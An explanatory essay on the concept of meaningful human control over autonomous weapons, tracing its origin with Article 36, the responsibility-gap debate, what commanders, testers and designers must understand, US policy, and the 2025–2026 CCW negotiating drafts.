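# Meaningful human control and how much the human must understand

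## What is meaningful human control, and what could the person in control be expected to understand?

Meaningful human control is the standard that humans keep enough control of an autonomous system to direct what it does and to answer for it. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined the phrase in 2013 in the debate over autonomous weapons, and by May 2014 it had become a major theme at a United Nations meeting of experts on such weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that many states at the meeting welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work.

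The standard has since spread well beyond weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, cite work that applies it to automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation, and examine a case in which software scores video interviews with job applicants. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for it as a standard for the US Department of Defense, with large language models and other general-purpose AI in mind.

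People have agreed more easily on the phrase "meaningful human control" than on what it means. For some, as UNIDIR noted, control means a person monitors the system and makes every critical decision. Others think designers exercise enough control by building a system that works reliably and predictably. On either view, someone has to know something about the system, but there is much less agreement about what they need to know.

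### Autonomous systems and the loop

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines an autonomous system as a machine or program that, once someone has activated it, performs some task on its own. The paper adds that the word "autonomy" means little until one names the task. A self-driving car, for example, steers itself, but a person still picks the destination. Autonomy also doesn't require intelligence. A toaster and a landmine are both simple devices that run without supervision, and they differ in the job they do.

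Writers usually describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. A human is "in the loop" when the machine does part of the job and then waits for a person before continuing. A human is "on the loop" when the machine can do the whole job while a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" when the machine does the whole job and nobody can intervene.

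For weapons, the task that matters most is selecting and engaging particular targets. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz class weapons of this kind as having a human in the loop, even though they steer themselves, because the submarine's crew had already chosen the ship. Air defence systems such as the American Patriot have a human on the loop. Incoming missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so the operators supervise the system and can switch it off, though perhaps only after it has fired wrongly once. At least 30 countries had or were developing such systems in 2015. Weapons with a human out of the loop were rare.

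The same hardware can have more than one label. For example, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) advertises its Mini Harpy, a small armed drone, as both "fully autonomous" and "man in the loop".

These labels describe a person's position but not what the person knows. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates the difference with someone who sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, so by the usual definition there is a human in the loop, but this person knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

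A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see knows where the target is only from sensors and computers, and another computer guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as being in control, because the pilot combines this information with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation, and then judges whether the shot is lawful. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, make the same point a premise of the standard: pressing a "fire" button on a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense.

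Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person in the loop may also lack control because they can influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or because they are in no position to understand what the system can really do.

There is more disagreement about whether a person can be in control from outside the loop. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a system running without supervision can still extend the will of the person who deploys it, and so remain under meaningful human control. In an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the concept's early developers also says the standard never required a human to push a button for every engagement, and calls the loop an unhelpful construct.

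### The responsibility gap

Much of the demand for human control comes from a worry that machines could cause harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Such a case is called a responsibility gap, a term from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004).

He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It specifies how the device will behave, and an operator who uses the device accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Even a candle has an implicit manual. The user is at fault for burning the house down with one, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

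Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard it was to cross, then uses these records to plan its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the rover made the records that led it into the hole only after it reached Mars. Matthias concludes that neither had enough control to take the blame. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for the particular failure.

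Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are clearly trying to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders. The system selected the soldiers as a target for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

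The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deployed it took on that risk. More importantly for Sparrow, a system that learns from experience can act in ways its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but, if it really selects its own targets, did not choose this one. That leaves the machine, but Sparrow thinks blame makes no sense unless punishment is possible, and punishment requires something that can suffer. He compares the machine to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them, yet are too young to bear the guilt. Since he holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, he concludes that using such weapons would be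 wrong.

These arguments have different weak points. Matthias's requires only a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. Sparrow thinks unpredictability is not enough, because an officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will land off target and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were like artillery in this respect. He thinks the gap opens only when a machine makes its own choices in some fuller sense, and he admits that the nature of that capacity "must remain somewhat mysterious".

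The artillery case also raises a difficulty for Matthias. He rejects the suggestion that people might predict a learning machine statistically, for instance by knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, on the ground that a statistic does not rule out error. But a gunner knows about stray shells only as a statistic, and few people would excuse the gunner for that reason. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion outright, arguing that the existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons.

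During the early phase of the Iraq War in 2003, a Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots. Horowitz and Scharre give this as a real example of a weapon striking targets that no human had chosen. Meaningful human control is partly an attempt to prevent such gaps between what humans decide and what weapons do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their philosophical account of it with that purpose in mind. Their account rests on two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

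### Four kinds of understanding

Control and blame both depend on what people know, but "understanding a system" can mean several things. Four of them recur in the debate:

- Knowledge of effects is knowing what a system is likely to do in given circumstances, and how bad the worst plausible outcome is.
- Knowledge of limits is knowing where a system works well, where it fails and how it fails.
- Knowledge of reasons is knowing why a system produced a particular output, in terms a person can assess.
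- Knowledge of mechanism is knowing the internal process, such as the computation in a neural network, that produces a system's outputs.

People can learn a lot about a system's effects and limits by testing it from outside. Most drivers know that their brakes work less well on ice without knowing much about brakes. Reasons and mechanism are harder to tell apart, because for simple devices the same description often covers both. The difference is clearer in people. A doctor can give the reasons for a diagnosis while knowing nothing about the activity in her own neurons, and her patient could not learn from a complete record of that activity whether the diagnosis was sound. As Matthias observes, nobody can look into another person's head, and examinations and psychological tests exist partly to make up for this.

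### A weapon that hunts radars

The Harpy, also made by IAI, shows how these kinds of knowledge can be spread among different people. It is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that flies over an area until its sensors detect an enemy air-defence radar and then dives into it. IAI's brochure *HARPY NG* (2025) describes it as a "fully autonomous" fire-and-forget weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks these radars. According to the company's website, forces can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

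That last feature takes the human out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radar. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless the crew fires it at a radar they already know about. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search. Its sensor need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's. Many writers treat the Harpy as a clear case of an autonomous weapon, though Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, caution that it is unclear whether any force has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

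Suppose for simplicity that the weapon recognises a target by comparing each signal it receives with a stored list of enemy radar signals.

The commander who orders the launch most needs to know the weapon's effects. She knows that within the next few hours it will probably dive into a radar on the list, somewhere in the search area, and how large the explosion will be. The worst plausible outcome depends on where the radars might be. If one is on the roof of a hospital, the weapon will do exactly what she expects, but with a result she would never have accepted. UNIDIR makes the general point that one can predict a system's action and still be surprised by its outcome in a particular setting.

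The tester knows the weapon's limits. He has flown it against decoys, radars that switch off halfway through the attack, and civilian transmitters with similar signals, and he knows which of these cause trouble. The commander knows this only if someone passes it on. UNIDIR warns that a weapon that behaves predictably for its designer may produce results in the field that a commander could not foresee.

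The designer has knowledge of mechanism, since she wrote the matching procedure and can follow a signal through it step by step. The design is simple enough that she can also supply knowledge of reasons. If an inquiry asks why the weapon struck a certain radar, she can answer that the radar's signal matched a particular entry on the list, and the inquiry can then judge whether that entry belonged there.

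Even so, none of the three knows at launch which radar the weapon will hit.

Hypothetically, the Harpy could use a neural network instead of the list. The network's behaviour would come from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from written rules. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. This change would have been unusual for a loitering munition in 2023. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 of these weapons and found references to AI technologies in only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

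If the network performs well in trials, the commander could forecast what the weapon will do as well as before, or better. The tester can still measure how often the network mistakes a civilian transmitter for a military radar, but he can no longer check his trials against a written rule to see which cases he has missed. If the network goes on learning in service, his measurements also go out of date because, as Matthias points out, the system he tested keeps changing.

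The designer loses the most, because she cannot read the network's weights as she could read the list. She has every weight and can recompute any output exactly, so in one sense her knowledge of the mechanism is complete. But Matthias described neural networks as black boxes because people have to infer what a network has learned from its responses to test patterns, and cannot see what it has failed to learn. When the inquiry asks why the weapon struck this radar, she can produce the arithmetic, but neither she, the commander nor the tester can give a reason that anyone could assess.

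Bode and Watts think this is serious enough to justify banning machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, citing its effect on predictability, explainability and accountability. Lawyers are still debating the underlying issue. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a commentary that followed a US Cyber Command legal conference, opens with the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the sense the law of armed conflict requires, if nobody can explain its outcome.

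One reading of meaningful human control requires that the person in control can find out why the system produced a particular output and judge whether the reason was a good one. The other requires only that the person can foresee the system's likely effects, including the worst plausible outcome, and has a working way to intervene.

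## What did the people who coined the standard ask the human to know?

The campaigners who coined "meaningful human control" mainly wanted the human to know what a weapon would do and where it might fail. They also wanted the human to have some understanding of why it picked its targets, but they were less consistent about this and never settled how much understanding was enough.

### From Berlin to Article 36

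The idea of meaningful human control predates the phrase. In October 2010 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that Sparrow helped to found, convened a workshop of experts in Berlin. Most participants endorsed a statement, which now appears alongside ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), warning of "the loss of human control" over lethal force. They held that machines should not decide on the use of force, and that at least one person must answer for each such decision "and its foreseeable consequences". Taken alone, that clause requires only knowledge of effects. But the Berlin group also wanted to prohibit armed autonomous weapons, so it had little reason to work out what the operators of such weapons should know.

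Article 36 added the word "meaningful" in April 2013, in a commentary on the British Ministry of Defence's doctrine for unmanned systems. As Horowitz and Scharre summarise it, the commentary required that the people planning an attack have adequate information, that a human take a positive action to start it, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome. The information covers the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target.

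The last item requires knowledge of reasons. If a computer proposes a building as a target, the commander needs to know what about the building led to the proposal, not just that the computer is usually right.

### Why "meaningful", and why "individual attacks"

Article 36 explained its choice of words in a background paper for a UN meeting in April 2016. It argued that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that merely pressing a button when a computer prompts you does not count as control. It concluded that some control is necessary and has to be substantial, and it used "meaningful" to mark that threshold.

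Article 36 did not think the adjective mattered much, because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would all be just as vague until states said what the control consists of. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, rests on a principle rather than an outcome, and suggests human meaning rather than something bureaucratic. Its later discussion paper, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), called the term a placeholder, though one that arguably brings in concerns about human dignity.

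The phrase "individual attacks" had more legal substance. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify that the target is a military objective, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call off the attack if circumstances change. Article 36 infers that the law assumes a new human judgement for each attack. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it must have some boundary in space and time. Otherwise a commander could approve a large operation on its broad expected results, even if some of the strikes within it would be unlawful when judged separately.

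Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the idea of a single attack. If a commander sends out a Harpy, a munition that seeks out radars, to search for hours and treats the whole flight as one attack, she has made one legal judgement about every radar it might find. Article 36 argues that people can assess the risk to civilians more accurately when they consider specific events, over a shorter time and in a smaller area. Its demand for control over individual attacks is therefore partly a demand that each decision be small enough for a person to know what she is deciding.

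People soon dropped this part of the phrase. UNIDIR noted in 2014 that people were already speaking of meaningful human control without saying whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines it as control over the selection and engagement of targets. The difference matters here because a commander can understand a weapon well and still know little about a particular attack.

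### The four elements of 2016

In the 2016 paper Article 36 broke human control down into four elements.

One part of the standard is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. A predictable weapon responds in expected ways, so this part requires knowing the weapon's effects. A reliable weapon seldom fails, and avoids the worst outcomes when it does. Someone must know the weapon's limits to establish that it is reliable.

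Transparency is harder to classify. Article 36 says it means that "practical users can understand how it works". This could mean that users know roughly what the sensor looks for and what confuses it, which is again knowledge of effects and limits, or that they can follow how a particular signal leads to a strike, which requires knowledge of reasons and perhaps of mechanism. If a Harpy matches signals against a stored list, users who learn the list have both kinds of understanding, but if a neural network replaces the list, they may know only the effects and limits.

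The 2017 paper leans towards the more demanding reading. In it, Article 36 proposes guidance for states' legal reviews of new weapons and asks reviewers to consider "transparency regarding the process of target categorization".

**Accurate information for the user.** The commander needs to know the outcome she is seeking, the technology and the setting. In particular, she needs to know the weapon's target profile, meaning the kinds of object it will treat as targets, whether she intends to target these, and how the weapon applies force, because a large explosive charge endangers more bystanders than a narrowly focused one. Most of this is knowledge of effects. The 2017 paper adds questions about limits, such as which other objects or people might fit the profile and what could make the matching less reliable.

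Article 36 argues that predictability depends above all on how a technology interacts with its environment. In environments of equal complexity, a weapon that roams a larger area or runs for longer is less predictable, and so less under control. But a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land.

This element does not repeat the 2013 demand for the reason behind each suggested target. The closest substitute is the target profile, from which the commander can learn what sort of thing the weapon will attack. The profile explains a particular strike only if someone can check the object against it afterwards, and that may be impossible if a neural network has learned the profile.

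**Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.** A person must decide to activate the weapon while the information about the setting is still current. If the weapon can run for a long time, someone may also need to be able to stop it. To know when to do so, they need up-to-date knowledge of its effects, so the 2017 paper asks what the system can report back to the commander and whether this is enough to judge if it should continue.

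Article 36 wants accountability rules to cover the commander, the people who make and maintain the technology, and those who supply information about the target area. It expects an investigation to start from the decision to activate the weapon, but notes that the fault may lie in a malfunction or bad information. It does not specify what investigators must be able to find out about the machine. However, to distinguish a malfunction from a bad order, someone has to reconstruct what happened inside the weapon, which requires some knowledge of its mechanism. An engineer is more likely to have that knowledge than the commander.

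### How much information is enough?

Horowitz and Scharre had approached the subject from the other direction a year earlier. They looked at how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews already use weapons, and asked what their control consists of. They found three components:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
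- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

The first two components mainly require knowledge of effects. The third adds knowledge of limits, which testers discover and operators learn in training. Horowitz and Scharre think people can control even a missile that nobody can recall after launch, because trained operators understand how it will behave in certain environments and what its limitations are. None of the components explicitly requires knowledge of reasons or of mechanism.

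An operator may still sometimes need to know the reasons for a program's output to judge whether an attack is lawful. If that output is the only evidence that a building is a military objective, an operator who does not know the basis for the output has little evidence to assess. This problem hardly arises in most of Horowitz and Scharre's examples, where sensors detect what is there and people decide whether to attack it.

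Horowitz and Scharre were reacting partly against a stricter proposal from ICRAC, which in 2014 demanded that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. They reply that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. In their view, a definition that rules out most of the weapons in history cannot identify what is new about autonomy. They prefer Article 36's word "adequate" to ICRAC's "full".

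This is a good objection to "full" awareness, but it is weaker support for the idea that existing practice sets the right standard for new weapons. Armies learned to manage with limited information about catapults and missiles, whose behaviour is fairly easy to describe. The same amount of information may be too little for a machine that has learned its own target profile.

The answer also depends on the purpose of the standard. Horowitz and Scharre explain that some supporters see it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing law. The human would then need whatever information a legal judgement requires. Others see it as a separate principle, so that a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre take no side in their primer, and CNAS (2015), the American think tank that published it, told diplomats that its work did not settle whether they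 should adopt the concept.

### A standard that varies with the weapon

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for a single formula. They give the human three functions: to stop malfunctions from harming protected people, to make it possible to hold someone responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions.

To perform these functions, military personnel need training in the limits of their weapons. The weapons must also meet two design requirements, interpretability and explainability. Interpretability means that operators can get information about the machine's data processing in a form they understand. Explainability, as Amoroso and Tamburrini use the word, means that the system can give an account of why it suggests or takes a course of action. This is the clearest requirement in any of these proposals that the human know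 the system's reasons. They concede that it was hard to meet with the neural networks of the time.

The amount of control varies along a scale that they adapted from Noel Sharkey, another founder of ICRAC:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses one.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can override it.
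5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that humans defined at activation, and nobody is involved after that.

By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules that take account of the mission, the place and the way the machine works. For example, level 4 might be enough for Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against incoming rockets. Level 3 might be enough if planners have already chosen the target, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Loitering, learning and operating in swarms are all reasons to require level 1 or 2. The Harpy loiters, so unless states agreed otherwise, a human would have to choose each radar it attacks.

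Explanations are more useful at some of these levels than at others. At level 1, the machine has made no choice to explain. At levels 2 and 3, an explanation can help a person decide whether to accept a target. At level 4, rockets may arrive too quickly for anyone to read an explanation before the system fires, so the supervisor must rely on knowing the system's limits and noticing when conditions fall outside them. An explanation would then be useful mainly to an investigator. If the required control varies with the weapon and its use, it seems natural for the required knowledge to vary too.

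### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses a different phrase. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with the current version on 25 January 2023.

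The directive is fairly specific about what operators should understand, and its requirements all concern effects and limits. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show which actions are the operator's job and which are the system's, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Before that, testing must provide enough confidence that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must break off or ask for further input.

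A separate provision covers reasons and mechanism. It requires the technology and its data to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". These personnel need not be the operators, so an engineer who can explain the weapon to an inquiry might be enough. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the policy more strongly, to mean that in practice commanders and operators must keep the ability to understand, intervene in and override the system.

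A US government paper of 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues for "judgment" over the language of loops because a loop falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. People exercise judgement when they authorise force, before deploying the weapon. The commentary adds that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which would make continuous oversight impossible. It also points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Most types do need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms can restart the process.

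Critics think the drawbacks of this flexibility outweigh its benefits. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. Article 36 accepts that judgement is necessary but describes control as the means of applying that judgement to the machine. A commander might judge a situation correctly at launch but have no way to act on what she learns an hour later.

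The American wording may soon become law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Is the phrase empty?

Even sympathetic writers have worried that "meaningful human control" means very little. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" or, worse, make open problems seem resolved. Amoroso and Tamburrini called it "little more than an empty box", although they also saw that its ambiguity helps states with different views negotiate.

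One reply is that law often leaves terms undefined. UNIDIR points out that treaties on the conduct of war don't define "unnecessary suffering" or "indiscriminate effects". Existing law can also limit how "meaningful human control" is read, if states agree that no reading may permit what the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already forbid. And Article 36 has given the phrase some content by turning its four elements into questions for weapons reviewers. The answers can affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile, for instance, might need tighter limits on where and how long it operates.

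These replies show that the phrase has some content, but they don't show that it has enough to settle hard cases. The review questions include whether people "sufficiently" understand a target profile but don't define what is sufficient, and Article 36 acknowledges that its framework sets no clear boundaries. A state can therefore endorse meaningful human control without taking a position on whether a commander must know why a machine acts as it does.

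### Who in a military chooses the target?

Merel Ekelhof raised a different objection in 2019, arguing that the phrase misdescribes how militaries choose targets. It suggests that one person understands the situation and decides, but targeting is usually the work of many people.

Horowitz and Scharre give examples in which it is hard to pick out one decision as the point of human control. When a pilot bombs a fixed target that others have planned in advance, lawyers, staff and commanders have already authorised the strike, and the pilot may have had no part in selecting the target. When aircraft support ground troops, a controller on the ground may make the main decision. When a squad enters a building to kill enemy fighters, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has approved the mission, and each soldier decides whether to fire.

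Horowitz and Scharre would divide the knowledge along with the work. No one needs to know everything, and each person is responsible for their own part, but relying on others does not excuse trusting them blindly. Article 36 also accepts that information may come from a wide network of people and machines, but says that an understanding of the aim, the technology and the setting must be brought together so that someone can make an informed judgement.

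Dividing the knowledge works well when everyone involved is human. A pilot who doubts a target can ask the analyst who proposed it, and the analyst can give reasons and take the blame if they were bad. If software replaces the analyst, the pilot loses both unless someone else can explain the software's proposals and answer for them. Ekelhof's objection therefore counts against the idea of a single controller, but someone still needs to understand the machine's part.

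### Can using the weapon itself be control?

A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further, arguing that using an autonomous weapon is itself a way of exercising human control. People write the software, and apart from malfunctions the software determines how the weapon behaves. The choice is therefore between a decision that a human makes during the attack and a process that humans specified earlier for a machine to carry out, rather than between a human decision and a machine's. The post followed a conference in March 2018 and does not represent the ICRC's position.

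On this view, meaningful human control consists of the human or technical measures that ensure an operation follows the commander's intent and the law. These may or may not require a person in or on the loop. The people responsible need to have shown that the weapon's effects will stay within legal and ethical limits, but they don't need to be able to explain each strike.

Article 36 rejects the idea that legal judgement can be written into software in advance. It argues that the law requires humans to judge a specific objective in the circumstances at the time, which a programmer cannot do for a target nobody has yet seen. A reader of the blog post similarly questioned whether a programmer's choice of software design amounts to a decision that a particular object is a military objective.

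Another reader asked how programmers could control what a machine learns after they have finished writing it, the problem Matthias had posed with his Mars rover. The post's author replied that developers would have to limit the behaviour the machine could learn and verify those limits beforehand. The author left open whether developers must anticipate every change in behaviour or only keep the changes within acceptable bounds, and whether lawyers should review each significant new behaviour or the learning process itself.

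## What do states and laws now require the human to understand?

Government experts in Geneva agreed in September 2026 that people should be able to understand the use of an autonomous weapon and the effects to expect from it. They dropped a clause that would also have required the weapon's behaviour to be explainable. European Union law on civilian AI goes further in one respect by giving some people a right to learn the reasons for a decision that a machine made or helped make about them, but it demands less of the person who supervises the machine.

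### The Geneva process

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so its members could regulate autonomous weapons by adding another protocol.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that in 2013 the member states asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on the subject. The experts met in May 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over the work. Despite its name, governments use the group to negotiate, though the ICRC, universities and campaigners can attend and speak.

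The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that 128 states would spend the last months of the talks discussing whether to agree on a non-binding text.

In 2023, the member states gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, describes the work in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as delegations commented on it.

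### The draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, contains wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus. It describes LAWS as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human has set the parameters of its targets, so the Harpy would count even if people had written its list of radar signals.

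The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer. Most of the knowledge it requires is about a weapon's effects. It would ban the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. It also advises states to ensure that a weapon's effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled" by the people responsible for using it. States can do this by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself.

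A weapon is generally more predictable in a smaller area and over a shorter time, as Article 36 argued, so limits on area and duration reduce what a commander has to know about how the weapon recognises its targets.

Another clause advises states to ensure that "the capabilities and limitations" of a weapon in its expected use, along with its anticipated effects in different circumstances, "are understood". The clause doesn't specify exactly who must understand them. The means it lists are testing, including realistic simulations of the weapon in use, and guidance, training and instruction for operators and those in the chain of command.

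The draft also recommends "understandable human-machine interfaces" to promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended engagements, but it does not define "understandable". An operator might understand an interface that shows only whether the weapon is searching or attacking, and which buttons stop it. One could argue that an understandable interface must also show why the weapon has picked a target, but nothing else in the draft supports that reading.

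States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". They should also review any change to an existing weapon that significantly affects how it finds and engages targets. These measures partly address Matthias's worry that a machine's behaviour can move away from what its makers tested. They still allow a weapon to learn within fixed parameters, for example by getting better at recognising the same class of radar.

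No clause in the draft requires anyone to know why a weapon engaged a particular target. A human must assess the legal obligations that apply, "in particular with regard to the effects" of the weapon's targeting functions, but a person can assess these effects without knowing why the weapon selected a target. States must also have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law. Investigators would presumably want to know the reason for a strike, but the draft does not require designers to build weapons that can provide this information.

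Suppose a commander sends out the hypothetical Harpy with a neural network. Testers have measured how often it mistakes civilian transmitters for military radars. She has confined it to a patch of desert for two hours and limited it to attacking at most one radar, and she can order it to self-destruct. She has probably met the draft's requirements on human control, even though nobody can explain why the network will pick one radar over another.

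The draft uses mandatory language for its bans and its rules on accountability, but uses "should" for its measures on testing, training and interfaces.

### Four disputed words

The next version, dated 5 June 2026, was more demanding. The South Korean news weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reports that it contained a clause under which states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the operation of their weapons to a sufficient degree. A list of documents from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that the chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July. The draft still contained the clause, so delegations were arguing over whether to keep it when the group met for the last time, from 31 August to 4 September.

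The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged them to do so. The ICRC argued that the clause, together with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, implements the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also said that realistic testing and adequately predictable targeting functions are essential to meaningful human control.

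The ICRC wants limits on targets as well as human understanding. It asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The December draft restricted these weapons to military objects, but the July draft no longer did. With such a restriction, a commander does not need to know as much about how the weapon selects targets, because fewer of the targets it could select are unlawful.

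Mexico and Peru supported the disputed words, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the last meetings. Mexico regarded predictability, explainability and traceability as a basis for meaningful human control and for accountability. Peru wanted to keep the requirements of predictability and reliability, and to mention the traceability and explainability of the weapon's effects. Ukraine, then at war and both using and facing drones, argued that predictability and reliability were common sense because any responsible user of a weapon would want them.

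Other delegations asked how much predictability would be enough. Australia could accept the terms with a qualifier such as "adequately". In its view, a weapon has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its effects within the law. Singapore also wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" restored, and noted that the United Arab Emirates, among others, kept asking what standard the clause set. Türkiye said it was unrealistic to demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for predictable weapons.

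A qualifier of this kind makes the clause easier to accept but harder to apply. Like Article 36's "sufficiently", it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. The Australian version at least ties the amount to a purpose, so a lawyer could ask whether an operator knew enough to make the legal judgements the attack required.

Britain proposed that one sentence should deal with predictability and reliability, and another with making a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. It preferred to leave out "traceable" because the term overlaps with explainability. Britain pointed out that engineers generally use it for the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the history of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Other readers might take it to mean that one can trace a strike back to an accountable person.

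This was the clearest demand any government made in that meeting for knowledge of reasons. It did not require operators to receive an explanation of each target before firing. The people who decide on a weapon's "development and use" include officials and engineers, and some of them might need an explanation only during testing or after an accident.

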